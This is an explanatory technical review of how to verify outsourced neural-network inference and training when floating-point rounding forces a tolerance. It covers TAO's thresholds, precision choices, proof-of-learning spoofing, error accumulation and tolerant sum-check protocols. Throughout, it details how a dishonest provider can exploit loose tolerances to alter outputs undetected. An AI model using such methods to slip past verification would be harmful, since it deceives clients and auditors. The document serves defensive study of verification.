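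The choice of targets limits the result more than the sample size does. At the original scale of the calibrated thresholds, the attacks on Qwen3-8B's nearest group moved the scores by an average of 0.77 points, or 4.2% of the gap, so the average gap in that group was about 18 points. Softmax turns a difference in scores into a ratio of probabilities by exponentiating it, so the model gave its top token roughly 65 million times the probability of a target 18 points behind. The nearest fifth of a large vocabulary contains thousands of tokens, so a random draw from it will almost never pick the second most likely token.

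A movement of 0.77 points would be enough to reverse the order of two tokens if the leader were no more than about 2.2 times as likely as the runner-up, for example with probabilities of 40% and 20%. At three times the scale, the average movement was 2.05 points, enough to overcome a ratio of almost 8. These figures come from attacks on distant targets, and nobody has shown that close runners-up move equally far. However, the movement was similar in all five groups, from 0.77 to 0.87 points at the original scale, so there is no obvious reason for it to vanish for closer candidates. The searches failed to force a randomly chosen wrong token, but this does not show that a provider cannot change the next token.

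Yao and colleagues recognize that small permitted differences can reverse a discrete choice. They propose that the parties commit in advance to a tie-break rule, such as alphabetical order or a choice based on a hash of public data. The rule would have to cover every gap that an attacker can close. If an attacker can close gaps of up to 0.77 points, the rule would often replace the model's first choice with a clearly less likely token. Two honest runs could also differ on whether the rule covers a candidate near the edge of its range.

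The study also counts an attack as successful only if it changes the winning class or token. Some networks return embeddings or other continuous values, and a small deviation in these can alter a later ranking without changing any choice inside the network. Yao and colleagues give altered advertisement embeddings as an example of targeted cheating, but none of the three tests covers outputs of this kind.

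TAO's zero may not hold for other checks. *The Blind Spots of Detection* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, reports that deviations no larger than normal differences between honest GPUs can still break a language model's output, often without the checks identifying the machine responsible. Its measurements cover groups of layers rather than single operators, so the result does not directly contradict TAO's zero.

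### Lower precision leaves more room

For the TAO tests, Yao and colleagues ran the models in 32-bit arithmetic. To reduce variation, they disabled approximate "fast math" and a faster GPU mode that shortens the numbers in 32-bit matrix products, and they selected deterministic library routines. On Qwen3-8B, the deterministic settings added only 0.3% to the running time. That figure does not include the extra time from using 32-bit arithmetic instead of the 16-bit formats common for language models.

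In BF16 the unit roundoff is 2^-8, which is 65,536 times larger than in 32-bit arithmetic. If a machine kept its running totals in BF16, the worst-case bound would not exist for sums of more than 256 numbers, because (n − 1)u would reach 1 and the denominator of γ would no longer be positive. For 4,096 numbers, the full probabilistic formula gives an error limit of about 1.9 times the sum of their magnitudes, so a provider could return zero for every sum and pass.

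Matrix products usually avoid this problem by keeping the running totals in 32 bits and rounding only the result to BF16. In the example of 4,096 numbers with random signs, the total was about 64, and BF16 values between 64 and 128 are 0.5 apart. Two honest runs whose 32-bit totals differ by a few ten-thousandths will therefore almost always store the same value. Perhaps once in a few thousand entries, the two totals fall on either side of a rounding boundary and the stored values differ by 0.5.

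A verifier must accept those jumps without knowing exactly where honest hardware will produce them. Percentile caps could keep the number of jumps low, but a provider could still choose their positions. This is an estimate for one operator, and the TAO study has no BF16 test to confirm it. Over several layers, the jumps also feed into later calculations, so honest differences become more frequent and more varied.

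*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, preprint) directly compares precisions. In its system, AFTune, the provider records the values that pass between blocks of layers, and trusted hardware later recomputes some of the blocks. Yao and colleagues fixed the permitted deviation and measured how often an attack succeeded, whereas Jin and colleagues searched for small changes that would alter the model's output and compared the size of those changes with the error of an honest recomputation.

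In many BF16 configurations, the harmful changes were no larger than the honest error, or only slightly larger, so a threshold tight enough to stop the attack would also reject many honest runs. In 32-bit arithmetic, the honest errors were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller and well below the smallest harmful change the search found. Jin and colleagues therefore call 32-bit arithmetic the minimum precision for verifying inference.

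The measurements also show that how much an attacker can change depends on where the verifier compares results. Larger blocks produced larger errors in honest runs, because more rounding error built up before each comparison. Smaller changes could alter the output if made near the end of the network, because fewer layers remained after the change. A tolerance that is safe for an early block may therefore be too loose for a late one.

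The searches by Jin and colleagues and by Yao and colleagues can both miss smaller harmful changes. This is less of a threat to the 32-bit result, because a better search would have to find harmful changes orders of magnitude smaller before they fit within the honest error. BF16 often has no such margin. Using 32-bit numbers avoids the problem, but each number takes twice the memory, and a client checking an existing BF16 service cannot change the format on its own.

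Jin and colleagues point out that an attacker needs repeated calculations through the model to find a harmful deviation, and has little time for them while a user waits for a reply. They describe this time pressure as a practical mitigation, not a security guarantee. It offers less protection when a client submits work in bulk and collects the results hours later.

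## What goes wrong when the bound is badly calibrated?

If the error bound is too wide, a provider can tamper by more than honest rounding would explain and still pass. If it is too narrow, honest providers fail, and in a system with deposits they lose money for correct work. A bound that is too narrow also tends to end up too wide, because honest providers who fail will complain while cheaters who pass have no reason to report it, so whoever maintains the bound hears mostly from people who want it wider.

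Engineers also have a reason to widen the bound. *Toward Reproducible Cross-Backend Compatibility for Deep Learning* (2025), which concerns running one model on different software, reports that a tolerance of 10^-6 flags tiny differences caused by the order of operations, and advises setting thresholds by what the end task can tolerate. This is sensible for debugging, where errors are not deliberate. But a cheating provider chooses its deviations, and a task that tolerates random noise may still fail under a deliberate change of the same size.

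### One bound, thousands of outputs

TAO's probabilistic bound can reject honest work even when its assumptions hold, because its 99.93% confidence applies to each output separately. Each output has a chance of up to 2exp(−8) of falling outside the bound, so an honest run with 4,096 outputs could have about 2.7 such failures on average. If outputs failed independently at that maximum rate, 94% of honest runs would have at least one failure, though actual failures should be much rarer.

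This flaw is cheap to repair. To keep the chance of any failure among N outputs below p, the verifier needs

N × 2exp(−λ²/2) ≤ p, which gives λ = √(2 ln(2N/p)).

For 4,096 outputs and p = 0.1%, λ rises from 4 to about 5.6, which widens the bound by roughly 40%. For a trillion outputs, it rises to about 8.4, which makes the bound about twice as wide as it was at λ = 4. This adjustment works even if the outputs are not independent, but the wider bound lets a cheater make larger changes without being detected.

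A larger λ does not help if the rounding errors within a sum don't average to zero. Suppose the three-digit machine starts at 100 and adds 0.4 a hundred times. Each addition gives 100.4, which the machine stores as 100, so it loses 0.4 every time. The exact sum is 140, so the honest answer of 100 is off by 40. The full probabilistic formula with λ = 4 allows an error of about 32 and rejects this run, while the worst-case bound allows an error of 140 and accepts it.

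The same thing happens in number formats used in practice. A running total that repeatedly adds 1 stops growing at 256 in BF16 and at about 16.8 million in 32-bit floating point. Sums of a few thousand terms of similar size are therefore fairly safe in 32 bits, but not if a kernel keeps its partial sums in BF16.

### How measured thresholds go wrong

Calibrated thresholds need no assumption about how rounding errors behave, but they depend on which runs someone measured. If a model's owner sets an operator's threshold to the largest difference seen on 50 inputs, and later inputs resemble those 50, the next input has about a 2% chance (1/51) of exceeding it, because each of the 51 inputs is equally likely to produce the largest difference. That chance applies to each operator, and a network has thousands of them, so without a safety margin honest runs would often exceed some threshold.

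Later inputs may also differ in kind from those in the sample, as Song found while testing his own rounding rules. PyTorch computes the activation function SiLU as x/(1 + e^−x). When x is below about −88.7, the exponential overflows and PyTorch returns exactly zero. A real run exceeded Song's first limit for this function by a factor of five, and he had to raise the limit's fixed part from 2^-126 to 2^-120.

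A dishonest challenger could exploit gaps like this if it can find inputs on which honest hardware produces unusually large errors. It could submit them as a customer, dispute the answer and collect part of the provider's deposit. A provider gains when the calibration inputs are more extreme than ordinary requests, because the bound is then too wide for those requests. Testing the thresholds on both a separate set of real requests and deliberately extreme values would reveal both problems.

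New hardware and software can make a good calibration obsolete. Song assumed that matrix products keep their partial sums in 32 bits, but PyTorch's default setting allows BF16 partial sums in some long products. On the small language model Qwen3-0.6B, errors during prompt processing exceeded the bound in 2,268 of 3,024 rows from two kinds of matrix product, by a factor of up to 31. On a small Llama model, the factor reached 39. Token generation was unaffected.

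The provider in this case has done nothing wrong, and there are two ways to accept its work. The provider can switch to 32-bit partial sums and 32-bit final scores, which reduced throughput by 1.2–2.7% in Song's test, or the verifier can accept a bound that he estimates would be 5 to 40 times looser. The looser bound would suit honest providers who want to keep the default, but a cheater with accurate hardware could use most of the added margin to introduce errors undetected. Song requires the 32-bit setting. Running the same inputs with the setting on and off is enough to reveal the difference.

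Karvonen and colleagues found a milder form of the problem when they pooled honest runs from two GPU types, the A100 and the H200. For the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, the pooled runs varied so much that it became harder to detect a provider who raised the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. When provider and verifier both used the same H200 setup, detection was about as strong as for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. A separate threshold for each GPU type would preserve this stronger detection, but the verifier would have to know which GPU the provider used, and a provider could falsely claim to use the noisier one.

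The threshold also depends on how the owner combines the measurements. TAO keeps the largest value over all runs, so a single unusual run can set the threshold. Suppose 299 of 300 comparisons show a difference of at most 10^-6, and one shows 10^-4 because of a faulty driver. With a safety factor of three, the threshold is 3 × 10^-4. If the owner used the 99th percentile instead of the maximum, it would be at most 3 × 10^-6. Adding more honest runs cannot lower a threshold based on the maximum. Anyone with the raw measurements can detect such an outlier by removing each run in turn and checking how far the threshold falls.

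Karvonen and colleagues limit the effect of outliers by capping each token's score and then averaging, so a few extreme tokens cannot move the honest range far. The cap also limits how much a single badly wrong token counts against a cheater. They tried other scores that give more weight to rare large deviations and report modest gains in some settings, such as detecting rare bugs.

A safety factor protects honest runs that nobody has measured from being rejected, so its size is a matter of judgment. Honest and dishonest providers both benefit from a larger factor. In TAO's attack study, tripling the thresholds let the simulated provider move the model's scores more than twice as far. Repeating the honest tests with smaller factors would show how much of the margin known hardware needs. If no honest run fails at a factor of 1.5, raising the factor to three protects only honest runs on unknown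 hardware or inputs.

A dishonest model owner can widen the bound through any of these choices. It can calibrate on extreme inputs, include a noisy device, keep the maximum and add a generous factor, and each step looks like ordinary caution. If the model is open, outsiders can check the calibration by repeating it. This check would be stronger if a random process chose the inputs after the owner had committed to the procedure, because the owner could not then pick inputs that favor a wide bound.

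Published experiments on manipulated calibration are hard to find. TAO's attack study takes the thresholds as given, and the main tests of DiFR and FlashProve-Next vary how the provider runs the model, not how the tolerance is measured. The closest evidence comes from proof-of-learning, a scheme for checking training, where an attack succeeded partly because the attackers chose verification settings that favored them.

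### Why no fixed tolerance accepts every honest run

Better measurement cannot solve every problem with a fixed threshold. When large terms cancel, a fixed percentage tolerance can reject honest runs, and Song argues that no other fixed tolerance accepts all honest runs either.

The exact sum of 2^30, 65, −63 and −2^30 is 2. Just above 2^30 (about a billion), neighboring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 128 apart.

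Three machines can all follow the rounding rules and get different results for 2^30 + 65 − 63 − 2^30. The first adds from left to right. It gets 2^30 + 65, which is nearer to 2^30 + 128 than to 2^30, so it stores 2^30 + 128. Subtracting 63 gives 2^30 + 65 again, which it rounds up to 2^30 + 128, and subtracting 2^30 leaves 128. The second machine adds 65 and −63 first and gets 2. Adding 2^30 gives 2^30 + 2, which it stores as 2^30, so it finishes with 0. The third cancels the two large numbers first and gets exactly 2.

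The answer 128 has a relative error of 6,300%, and starting from a number larger than 2^30 can make the relative error larger still. A fixed absolute tolerance also fails, because multiplying all four numbers by a power of two multiplies the honest errors by the same factor, and a large enough power makes them exceed any tolerance narrow enough to be useful elsewhere. A combined tolerance of a + r|s|, where s is the exact sum, fails too. Someone can first choose enough cancellation that the honest error exceeds r|s|, then scale the numbers up until it exceeds the whole tolerance.

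Song's result also covers rules that set the tolerance from the overall size of a layer's reference output and of the change the layer makes. Both sizes are measured after cancellation, so they do not show how large the canceled terms were.

Song accepts that a fixed tolerance may work well on ordinary inputs, but needs a stronger guarantee because the proofs are meant to keep the model's internal values secret, and whether an honest run fails depends on those values. If about one response in a million fails, someone who sends a million requests has roughly a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure, and each failure reveals something about the hidden computation. With an open model there is less to hide, and a verifier could rerun the check after a rare failure. The argument therefore matters most for closed models and for systems that penalize a provider after one failure.

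### Bounds from declared rounding rules

FlashProve-Next replaces the fixed tolerance with a radius that the proof computes from the inputs of each operator it checks. For a sum of products a_1b_1 + … + a_nb_n, the declared rounding rule has the form

|computed − exact| ≤ γ_h × (|a_1b_1| + … + |a_nb_n|) + η.

The depth of the additions is h, and η is a small fixed allowance for values too small for the number format. In the example with 2^30, each number can be treated as a product with 1. The magnitudes add up to about 2.1 billion and the depth is at most 3, so the radius is about 384. The bound accepts 128, 0 and 2, but also every other answer between about −382 and 386. Any bound centered on the exact sum needs a radius of at least 126 to accept the honest answer 128, so this one is about three times wider than necessary for these runs.

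When several small steps lie between two recorded values, the proof carries the radius from one to the next, as TAO does. Let o(x) be the exact output of a step. If the step's input is uncertain, let Λ be the furthest that o(x) can move within that uncertainty. The new radius is

(1 + u)Λ + u|o(x)| + η.

For example, if a machine stores a number x twice with relative error of at most u each time, the radius is u|x| after the first store and (1 + u)u|x| + u|x| = (2u + u²)|x| after the second. The second radius is exactly the largest error two such stores can produce.

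Leaving out the fixed allowance η can cause honest providers to fail, even though η looks negligible. Song constructs an attention step in which 1,024 entries have weights of about 2^-151 and values of 2^60. In 32-bit arithmetic each weight rounds to zero, so an honest kernel returns zero, while the exact result is about 2^-81. A purely relative bound allows only a tiny fraction of that result as error, so the honest kernel fails unless η is added.

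A radius carried through several matrix products quickly grows too large to be useful. Song computed a rigorous bound from one layer boundary to the next on Qwen3-0.6B, and its median size was 7 × 10^87 times the change the layer makes. This bound covers honest runs but excludes almost nothing. FlashProve-Next therefore records the inputs of every matrix product and attention step, so each radius covers only a few operations.

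These bounds are reliable for honest providers only if the kernels obey their declared rules. In tests on two small language models, none of 392,928 recorded blocks fell outside its bound after Song corrected the SiLU limit and switched PyTorch to 32-bit partial sums. Later tests on five models with newer hardware also produced no false rejections among about 1.85 million blocks of matrix products and similar steps. The first set came from only 24 prompts, so its blocks are far from independent, and it did not include operator inputs designed to break the rules. All these results come from Song's own preprint, and he describes them as support for the assumption, not proof.

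Engineers can test the rules one operator at a time by comparing a kernel's output with exact arithmetic on difficult inputs. If a kernel breaks its rule, honest proofs fail, but cheaters don't find it easier to pass. The danger is that someone then loosens the rule to stop the failures. Under Song's scheme, a provider must declare its kernels before deployment and cannot loosen their rules for the same committed model. After a failure, it must disclose the problem and withdraw or fix the configuration through a public update. The update could still contain a looser rule, up to the public cap, but clients would know that the commitment had changed.

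### Proof-of-learning

Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning in 2021 to show that someone had really trained a model and not stolen it. The trainer saves the model's weights every k steps, along with a record of the training data and settings. To check an interval, the verifier starts from one saved set of weights W_t, repeats the k steps and obtains W′_(t+k). It accepts the interval if the result is close to the next saved weights:

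d(W_(t+k), W′_(t+k)) ≤ δ.

*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a calibration in which δ must be larger than the greatest difference seen when honest training is repeated, but smaller than the distance between two models trained separately with different data orders. Any value between these limits is allowed, and the gap can be large. To save effort, the verifier may check only the few largest weight changes in each pass through the data.

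Zhang and colleagues showed how an attacker who already has the final weights could fabricate a training history. They chose a sequence of intermediate weights, each less than δ from the next, then altered the training data until each training step barely changed the weights. The verifier's replay therefore stayed close to its starting point, which was within δ of the next intermediate weights. In most of their settings, the false history took fewer resources to produce than honest training and reproduced with a smaller error.

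Congyu Fang and the seven researchers who proposed the original scheme examined the attack a year later in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022). They found that it had depended on generous settings. On the image dataset CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues had used k = 100 and δ = 0.1, where δ is a fraction of the distance between separately trained models. When Fang and colleagues reduced both numbers by a factor of ten, the attack no longer worked. They note that the verifier should choose k, so an attacker should not be able to create these conditions.

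The scheme was still insecure, because Fang and colleagues found an attack that needed less computation and did not depend on favorable settings. If the attacker claims a weight change g and the verifier reproduces a change g′, the distance between the two results is at most |g| + |g′|, so any interval passes if both |g| and |g′| are smaller than δ/2. An attacker can meet this condition without any training by using closely spaced weights and declaring a learning rate near zero. In tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with δ = 0.008, the verifier checked every step of the false histories, and the distance stayed well below the threshold each time.

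In proof-of-learning, the attacker made the result much smaller than the fixed tolerance, so even a completely wrong update fell within it. This is the opposite of the cancellation example, where the tolerance was too narrow because an honest error could be much larger than the result.

Fang and colleagues identify imprecise noise tolerance as a basic weakness of the scheme. They prove that, under mild conditions on the noise, there is a smallest threshold that accepts a chosen share of honest steps. If false steps follow a known distribution, there is also a largest threshold that keeps their acceptance rate below a chosen limit. When the largest threshold is below the smallest, no threshold achieves both aims. Nobody knows how to construct the best threshold in practice, because the noise depends on the hardware and software. A real attacker also has no reason to follow a fixed distribution.

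Checking only the largest changes created a second weakness. When the verifier checked five intervals per pass, an attacker could make five large, valid changes and invent the rest. In the tests by Fang and colleagues, the verifier always selected the valid changes.

Fang and colleagues partly repair the threshold by replacing δ with the smaller of |g| and |g′|, so a near-zero replay gives a near-zero tolerance. They report that this rule stopped all the known attacks, but they do not claim that it is the best possible. The two changes can still point almost 60 degrees apart, because the rule only requires the distance between g and g′ to be the shortest side of the triangle they form.

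They also recommend that the trainer commit to all its data in advance and timestamp the proof. This prevents an attacker from seeing which steps the verifier selects and then inventing data for them.

An attacker has fewer free choices in inference than in proof-of-learning, where the trainer supplied the data and the learning rate. An inference provider works with the client's input and, in systems such as TAO, with committed weights. An inference verifier can also compare one operator on identical inputs, for which rounding theory gives a usable bound. Fang and colleagues had no comparable formula for training noise, which builds up over k steps. The closest parallel to k in inference is the size of the block between two comparisons, since larger blocks also produce larger errors in honest runs and need a wider tolerance.

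A provider running inference can use a trick similar to making a step too small to fail. It can skip work and record zeros as the inputs to a matrix product, so the correct output is also zero. Song found that such steps passed his check with zero error, and he had to change how his system counts skipped work.

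## Can many permitted errors add up to a wrong answer?

Most of the bounds described so far limit the error in each step of a network separately. A provider can stay within all of them and still return an answer far from the correct one if the small errors add up or later steps enlarge them.

### Local checks and end-to-end checks

In a *local check*, the verifier recomputes a single operator from the inputs that the provider reports. If the provider has shifted those inputs by a permitted amount, the verifier computes the correct result for the shifted inputs and compares against that. The error bound applies to each operator separately, and the verifier doesn't track the total error. In an *end-to-end check*, the verifier runs the whole network from the client's input and compares the final outputs. This catches the combined effect of all deviations, but it requires a full run, and the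 tolerance has to cover all the rounding differences that build up between honest runs.

In TAO, the challenger first checks the answer by rerunning the whole model, and the dispute ends with a local check of the one disputed operator. Suppose a provider adds a permitted deviation at each of 2,000 operators, and together they push the answer well past the threshold. The answer is wrong, but every operator passes its local check. Under the rules Yao and colleagues published, the challenger loses at the final check if it names a part of the network, or when its time runs out if it finds no part to name.

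The calibrated thresholds also allow the provider more error than a check of a single operator needs to allow. The owner measures them by running the whole model on each GPU, so the difference at any operator includes differences carried over from earlier operators. In the final check, both sides run one operator on the same inputs, so honest results should differ only by that operator's own rounding.

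### How later layers enlarge an error

Call a layer's *gain* the largest factor by which it can enlarge a difference between two inputs. Let a_k be the gain of layer k, b_k the deviation that the verifier permits there, and e_k the error after that layer. The layer enlarges the error it inherits by at most its gain, and the provider can add the permitted deviation on top:

e_k ≤ a_k e_(k−1) + b_k.

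Starting from e_0 = 0 and applying this rule through all L layers gives

e_L ≤ b_L + a_L b_(L−1) + a_L a_(L−1) b_(L−2) + …

*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) proves that in any layered network, each deviation contributes to the output error in proportion to the gains of all the layers after it.

If a network has 36 layers with a permitted deviation of 10^-5 at each, and every gain is 1, the final error is at most 3.6 × 10^-4. If every gain is 1.2, the limit is 10^-5 × (1.2^36 − 1)/0.2, or about 0.035, which is about 100 times larger. With a gain of 1.5, the limit is about 44. With a gain of 0.9, the error stays below 10^-4 however many layers the network has. When the gain is 1.2, the first ten layers contribute about 84% of the limit because their deviations pass through the most layers.

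A verifier who knows only the permitted deviations therefore cannot bound the final error. Zamir (2026) proves this with a counterexample in *A Note on Non-Composability of Layerwise Approximate Verification for Neural Inference*. Any network can be rewritten so that it computes the same function, but errors no larger than ordinary approximation error can move the output anywhere within a chosen range. For example, suppose someone adds a channel that is always zero in exact arithmetic, multiplies it by a million near the end of the network, and adds the result to the output. The model behaves as before, but a provider who reports 10^-5 in that channel moves the output by 10. Zamir's result concerns networks rewritten for this purpose, so it does not show that ordinary trained networks are this sensitive.

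Gain also depends on the direction of an error. Suppose an output entry is a sum of 4,096 inputs, each multiplied by a weight of 1/64 or −1/64. If every input has an error of 10^-5 with a random sign, the errors mostly cancel and the output is typically off by about 10^-5, a gain of 1. A provider who matches the sign of each error to the sign of its weight shifts the output by 64 × 10^-5. The provider gets this full shift only in one chosen entry, because other entries have different weights, but that may be enough to make the answer wrong.

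Multiplying the worst-case gains of all layers gives a rigorous limit, but with a gain of 64 in each of 36 layers, that limit is about 10^65. A tighter limit has to track the set of values that each layer could produce. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that, for language models, the sets that enclose the results of attention and other layers often become too loose to support a conclusion, and that a whole model may be too large to handle at once. It works around this by building each layer's set from the adversarial inputs that actually reach that layer, which leaves out attacks that nobody has tried. Song's bound from one layer boundary to the next failed for a similar reason.

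Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a certificate for exact arithmetic would still not cover the deployed network, because the network's floating-point output can fall outside the certified bounds. A forward error bound limits how far the final result can be from the exact one. Bitan and colleagues note that when a prover controls the direction of each error, only such a bound shows how much the prover can change the result unnoticed. They consider the bound easy to obtain for well-behaved computations but inherently difficult for neural networks.

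### Does TAO's flat error profile rule out accumulation?

Yao and colleagues make non-accumulation one of TAO's security goals, meaning that permitted deviations at individual operators should not combine into a large error in the task. As evidence, they plot the average difference between GPUs at each operator against the operator's position in the network. The profile is nearly flat for BERT-large, Qwen3-8B and ResNet-152, with typical differences of 10^-6 to 10^-5 and a few local spikes. They conclude that changing an output would take many tiny, coordinated deviations.

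The plot is good evidence about noise from an honest provider, which has no preferred direction. If every gain is 1, 5,000 independent errors of 10^-5 typically add up to about 7 × 10^-4, while 5,000 deviations of that size in the same direction add up to 0.05. The same flat profile is compatible with both totals. The thresholds are also wider at the spikes, so a provider can concentrate its changes there.

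Only the attack study tests coordinated deviations. Under the calibrated thresholds, all its attacks failed to reach their distant targets, but the permitted deviations still accumulated enough to move Qwen3-8B's scores by about 0.8 points on average. That is about 80,000 times a single deviation of 10^-5, and 16 times the 0.05 that 5,000 such deviations would add up to if they were aligned and later operators left their size unchanged. Either later operators enlarged the deviations or the search used the wider thresholds at the spikes and extremes.

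In the tests by Jin and colleagues, however, changes to early layers had to be larger than changes to late ones to alter the output, which suggests that the layers in between damped them. A direct test would add deviations of equal size to the same operators, once with random signs and once with the signs an attacker would choose, and compare the final outputs.

### The sum-check protocol

With an interactive proof, a verifier can check the final result directly. The usual building block is the *sum-check protocol*, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992. It lets a provider convince a verifier of the value of a very long sum that the verifier never adds up. The sum adds the values of a known polynomial at every setting of its v variables to 0 or 1, so it has 2^v terms. Inner products and matrix products can be written in this form.

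Take g(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3xy. When x and y are each 0 or 1, its four values are 1, 1, 3 and 6, so the sum is 11. The protocol runs as follows.

1. The provider claims 11 and sends a polynomial that leaves x open and sums over y: p(x) = g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) = 2 + 7x.
2. The verifier checks that p(0) + p(1) = 2 + 9 = 11. It then picks a random value for x, say 4, which turns the claim about the sum into a claim that p(4) = 30.
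3. The provider sends q(y) = g(4, y) = 9 + 12y. The verifier checks that q(0) + q(1) = 9 + 21 = 30 and picks a random value for y, say 5.
4. The verifier computes g(4, 5) = 69 for itself and checks that q(5) is also 69.

With 30 variables, the sum has about a billion terms, but the verifier needs only 30 such rounds and one evaluation of g.

A provider who claims 12 must send a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 12, so it cannot send 2 + 7x, whose values add up to 11. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so if the verifier picks its point at random from a huge set, the false claim almost certainly leads to another false claim. The last claim is about a value that the verifier computes itself, so in exact arithmetic the verifier detects any remaining error, however small.

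### Why a tolerance weakens it

With rounding, the verifier has to accept small mismatches, so a cheating provider no longer needs to remove its error, only to shrink it. In the example, the provider who claims 12 can send 2.5 + 7x. The values at 0 and 1 add up to exactly 12, and whichever point the verifier picks, the next claim is only 0.5 too high. In general, a provider whose sum is off by D can add D/2 to its polynomial, which passes the round's check exactly and halves the error. After 20 rounds, an error of 1 has shrunk to 2^-20, just under 10^-6, so a verifier who uses a fixed tolerance of 10^-6 throughout will always accept it.

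Bitan and colleagues confirm this arithmetic. For variables that take the values 0 and 1, a provider who passes a round exactly must send a polynomial that is off by at least D/2 somewhere, and the constant shift achieves that minimum. Their protocol therefore halves the tolerance in each round too. A tolerance that starts at t is t/2^20 after 20 rounds, so a provider who halves the error each round can get a false claim through only if the claim was within t of the true value at the start.

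The provider can often get away with a larger error by adding Dx to its polynomial instead of the constant D/2. The added term is 0 at x = 0 and D at x = 1, so if the verifier draws r uniformly between 0 and 1, the next error is Dr. This is above D/2 as often as below it, but the draws multiply from round to round, so very small draws help the provider more than large draws hurt it. After 20 rounds, an initial error of D has shrunk to below about 3 × 10^-9 times D in half of all runs, which is more than 300 times smaller than halving would make it. A claim that is off by 300t therefore passes about half the time.

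To limit such gambles, Bitan and colleagues use Remez inequalities, results from approximation theory about how often a polynomial can be small. If a polynomial of degree 2 reaches size M somewhere on an interval, it can stay below a millionth of M on at most 0.4% of that interval. Bitan and colleagues treat the shrinkage in each round as a random factor and bound the chance that the product of all the factors is small enough to fool the verifier. Their limit on the chance of accepting a claim that is off by more than D is

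vd/N + 2^v × ((v + 1)t/D)^(1/c).

Here N is the number of points the verifier can choose from, and c is about 3d for real numbers and 2d for complex numbers. Using a separate limit for each round would require a much larger gap between t and D than analyzing all the rounds together.

Even so, for an inner product of about a billion terms, D has to be 2^111 times the starting tolerance t before the verifier rejects a false claim at least half the time. Lowering the chance of acceptance below 2^-30 raises that ratio to 2^227. Bitan and colleagues point out that 111 bits fit in two extra 64-bit words, which is modest for a cryptographic protocol. But a verifier who wants D to be 0.01 needs t to be about 4 × 10^-36, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic cannot support.

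A provider has a further advantage if a hash function supplies the random points, as in FlashProve-Next's default mode. It can retry each round until it draws a point that slightly shrinks the error, then move on to the next round. Bitan and colleagues construct this strategy and find that each try succeeds with probability roughly (t/D)^(1/(vd)). For the billion-term example, with v = 30, d = 2 and a gap of 111 bits, that is about 28%, so a few tries per round are enough. Reducing that probability to 2^-40 would take a gap of about 2,400 bits. Bitan and colleagues also conjecture that running many copies of the protocol in parallel would restore security without finer arithmetic.

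### From one sum to a layered circuit

A network consists of many sums that feed into each other. Bitan and colleagues left this case open, partly because a polynomial in many variables can be small over most of its domain but large elsewhere. Das and colleagues address the case in their preprint by adapting GKR, a protocol that Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum introduced in 2008 for circuits made of layers of simple gates. The provider makes a claim about the output. A sum-check reduces that claim to two claims about the values one layer closer to the input, and the verifier merges these into one. The process repeats until the claim is about the input, which the verifier knows.

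The original protocol merges the two claims by moving to a random point on the line through the two points where they apply. The error limits used by Das and colleagues hold on the unit circle, the set of complex numbers of size 1, but a point on that line usually lies off the circle. They therefore label the gates with points on the circle, keep both evaluation points, and multiply one claim by a random number w from the circle before adding it to the other. If the two claims are off by e and f, the merged claim is off by e + wf, which is small only if w turns f almost exactly opposite to e. For errors of equal size, the merged error falls below 1% of that size for only about 0.3% of the choices of w.

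Das and colleagues choose the thresholds backward, from the input to the output. The last check, at the input, must allow for the verifier's own rounding. The threshold one step earlier must be large enough that any error above it almost always leaves an error above the last threshold. Repeating this for every step gives D, the smallest output error that the verifier promises to catch. Errors from different layers cannot combine into a wrong answer undetected, because the thresholds already account for how much an error can shrink from one check to the next.

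Each layer widens the gap between D0, within which honest results must pass, and D. For a circuit with L layers and S gates, whose values never exceed B in size, the number of bits in D/D0 is at most on the order of

L × log S × log(L log S / p) + L × log B,

where p is the chance of accepting a false claim. This formula holds for D of at most 1 and a standard encoding of the circuit. The gap grows roughly in proportion to depth, but the proportion is large. The formula leaves out a constant factor. If that factor were 1, a circuit with 100 layers and a billion gates would need about 38,000 bits at p = 1/2, while a 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant bits. The formula gives a precision that is sufficient, so a real system might manage with less.

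The guarantee covers the final output, so a network that amplifies errors requires the honest provider to compute more precisely but doesn't increase the final error a cheater can introduce. In the 36-layer example with a gain of 1.2, the honest provider would need about 12 extra bits of precision to keep its final error as small as a single layer's.

Deployed networks don't fit this scheme directly. The circuits in the theorem only add and multiply, whereas language models also use exponentials, divisions, square roots and comparisons. Polynomials can approximate many of these functions, but they make the circuit deeper, and the provider ends up proving the computation of a slightly different model. The verifier also needs a public limit on the size of every gate's value, because multiplication scales an error in one factor by the size of the other. The proof also requires intermediate values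 far more accurate than those from a normal 16-bit or 32-bit run, so a provider could not reuse the values its GPU produced while serving the client.

### Near-ties in tokens and experts

If the verifier accepts any score within t of its own, the provider can shift the gap between two tokens' scores by up to 2t. The provider can therefore pick either token when their scores are within 2t of each other, and even a small t does not limit how much that choice changes the rest of the output.

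Mixture-of-experts models also make choices of this kind inside each layer. The layer has several alternative blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to the few it scores highest. When the last expert chosen and the first one left out are nearly tied, a rounding difference can decide which of them runs, and their outputs may be very different. An arbitrarily small change in the layer's input can therefore make its output jump, so the layer has no finite gain and the formula for adding up errors no longer applies.

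Even if these near-ties are rare in individual routing decisions, many answers can contain one. A model with 36 such layers makes 18,000 routing decisions for 500 tokens. If each decision had an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of being a near-tie, 83% of answers of that length would contain at least one.

Expert routing also complicates calibration. If two GPUs send the same token to different experts during calibration, their results differ by the full jump. TAO keeps the largest difference over all calibration runs, so its upper thresholds would be far too loose for inputs without a tie. TAO's tests included no models with expert routing. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses it, and switched experts may partly explain why its honest runs varied so much in the tests by Karvonen and colleagues.

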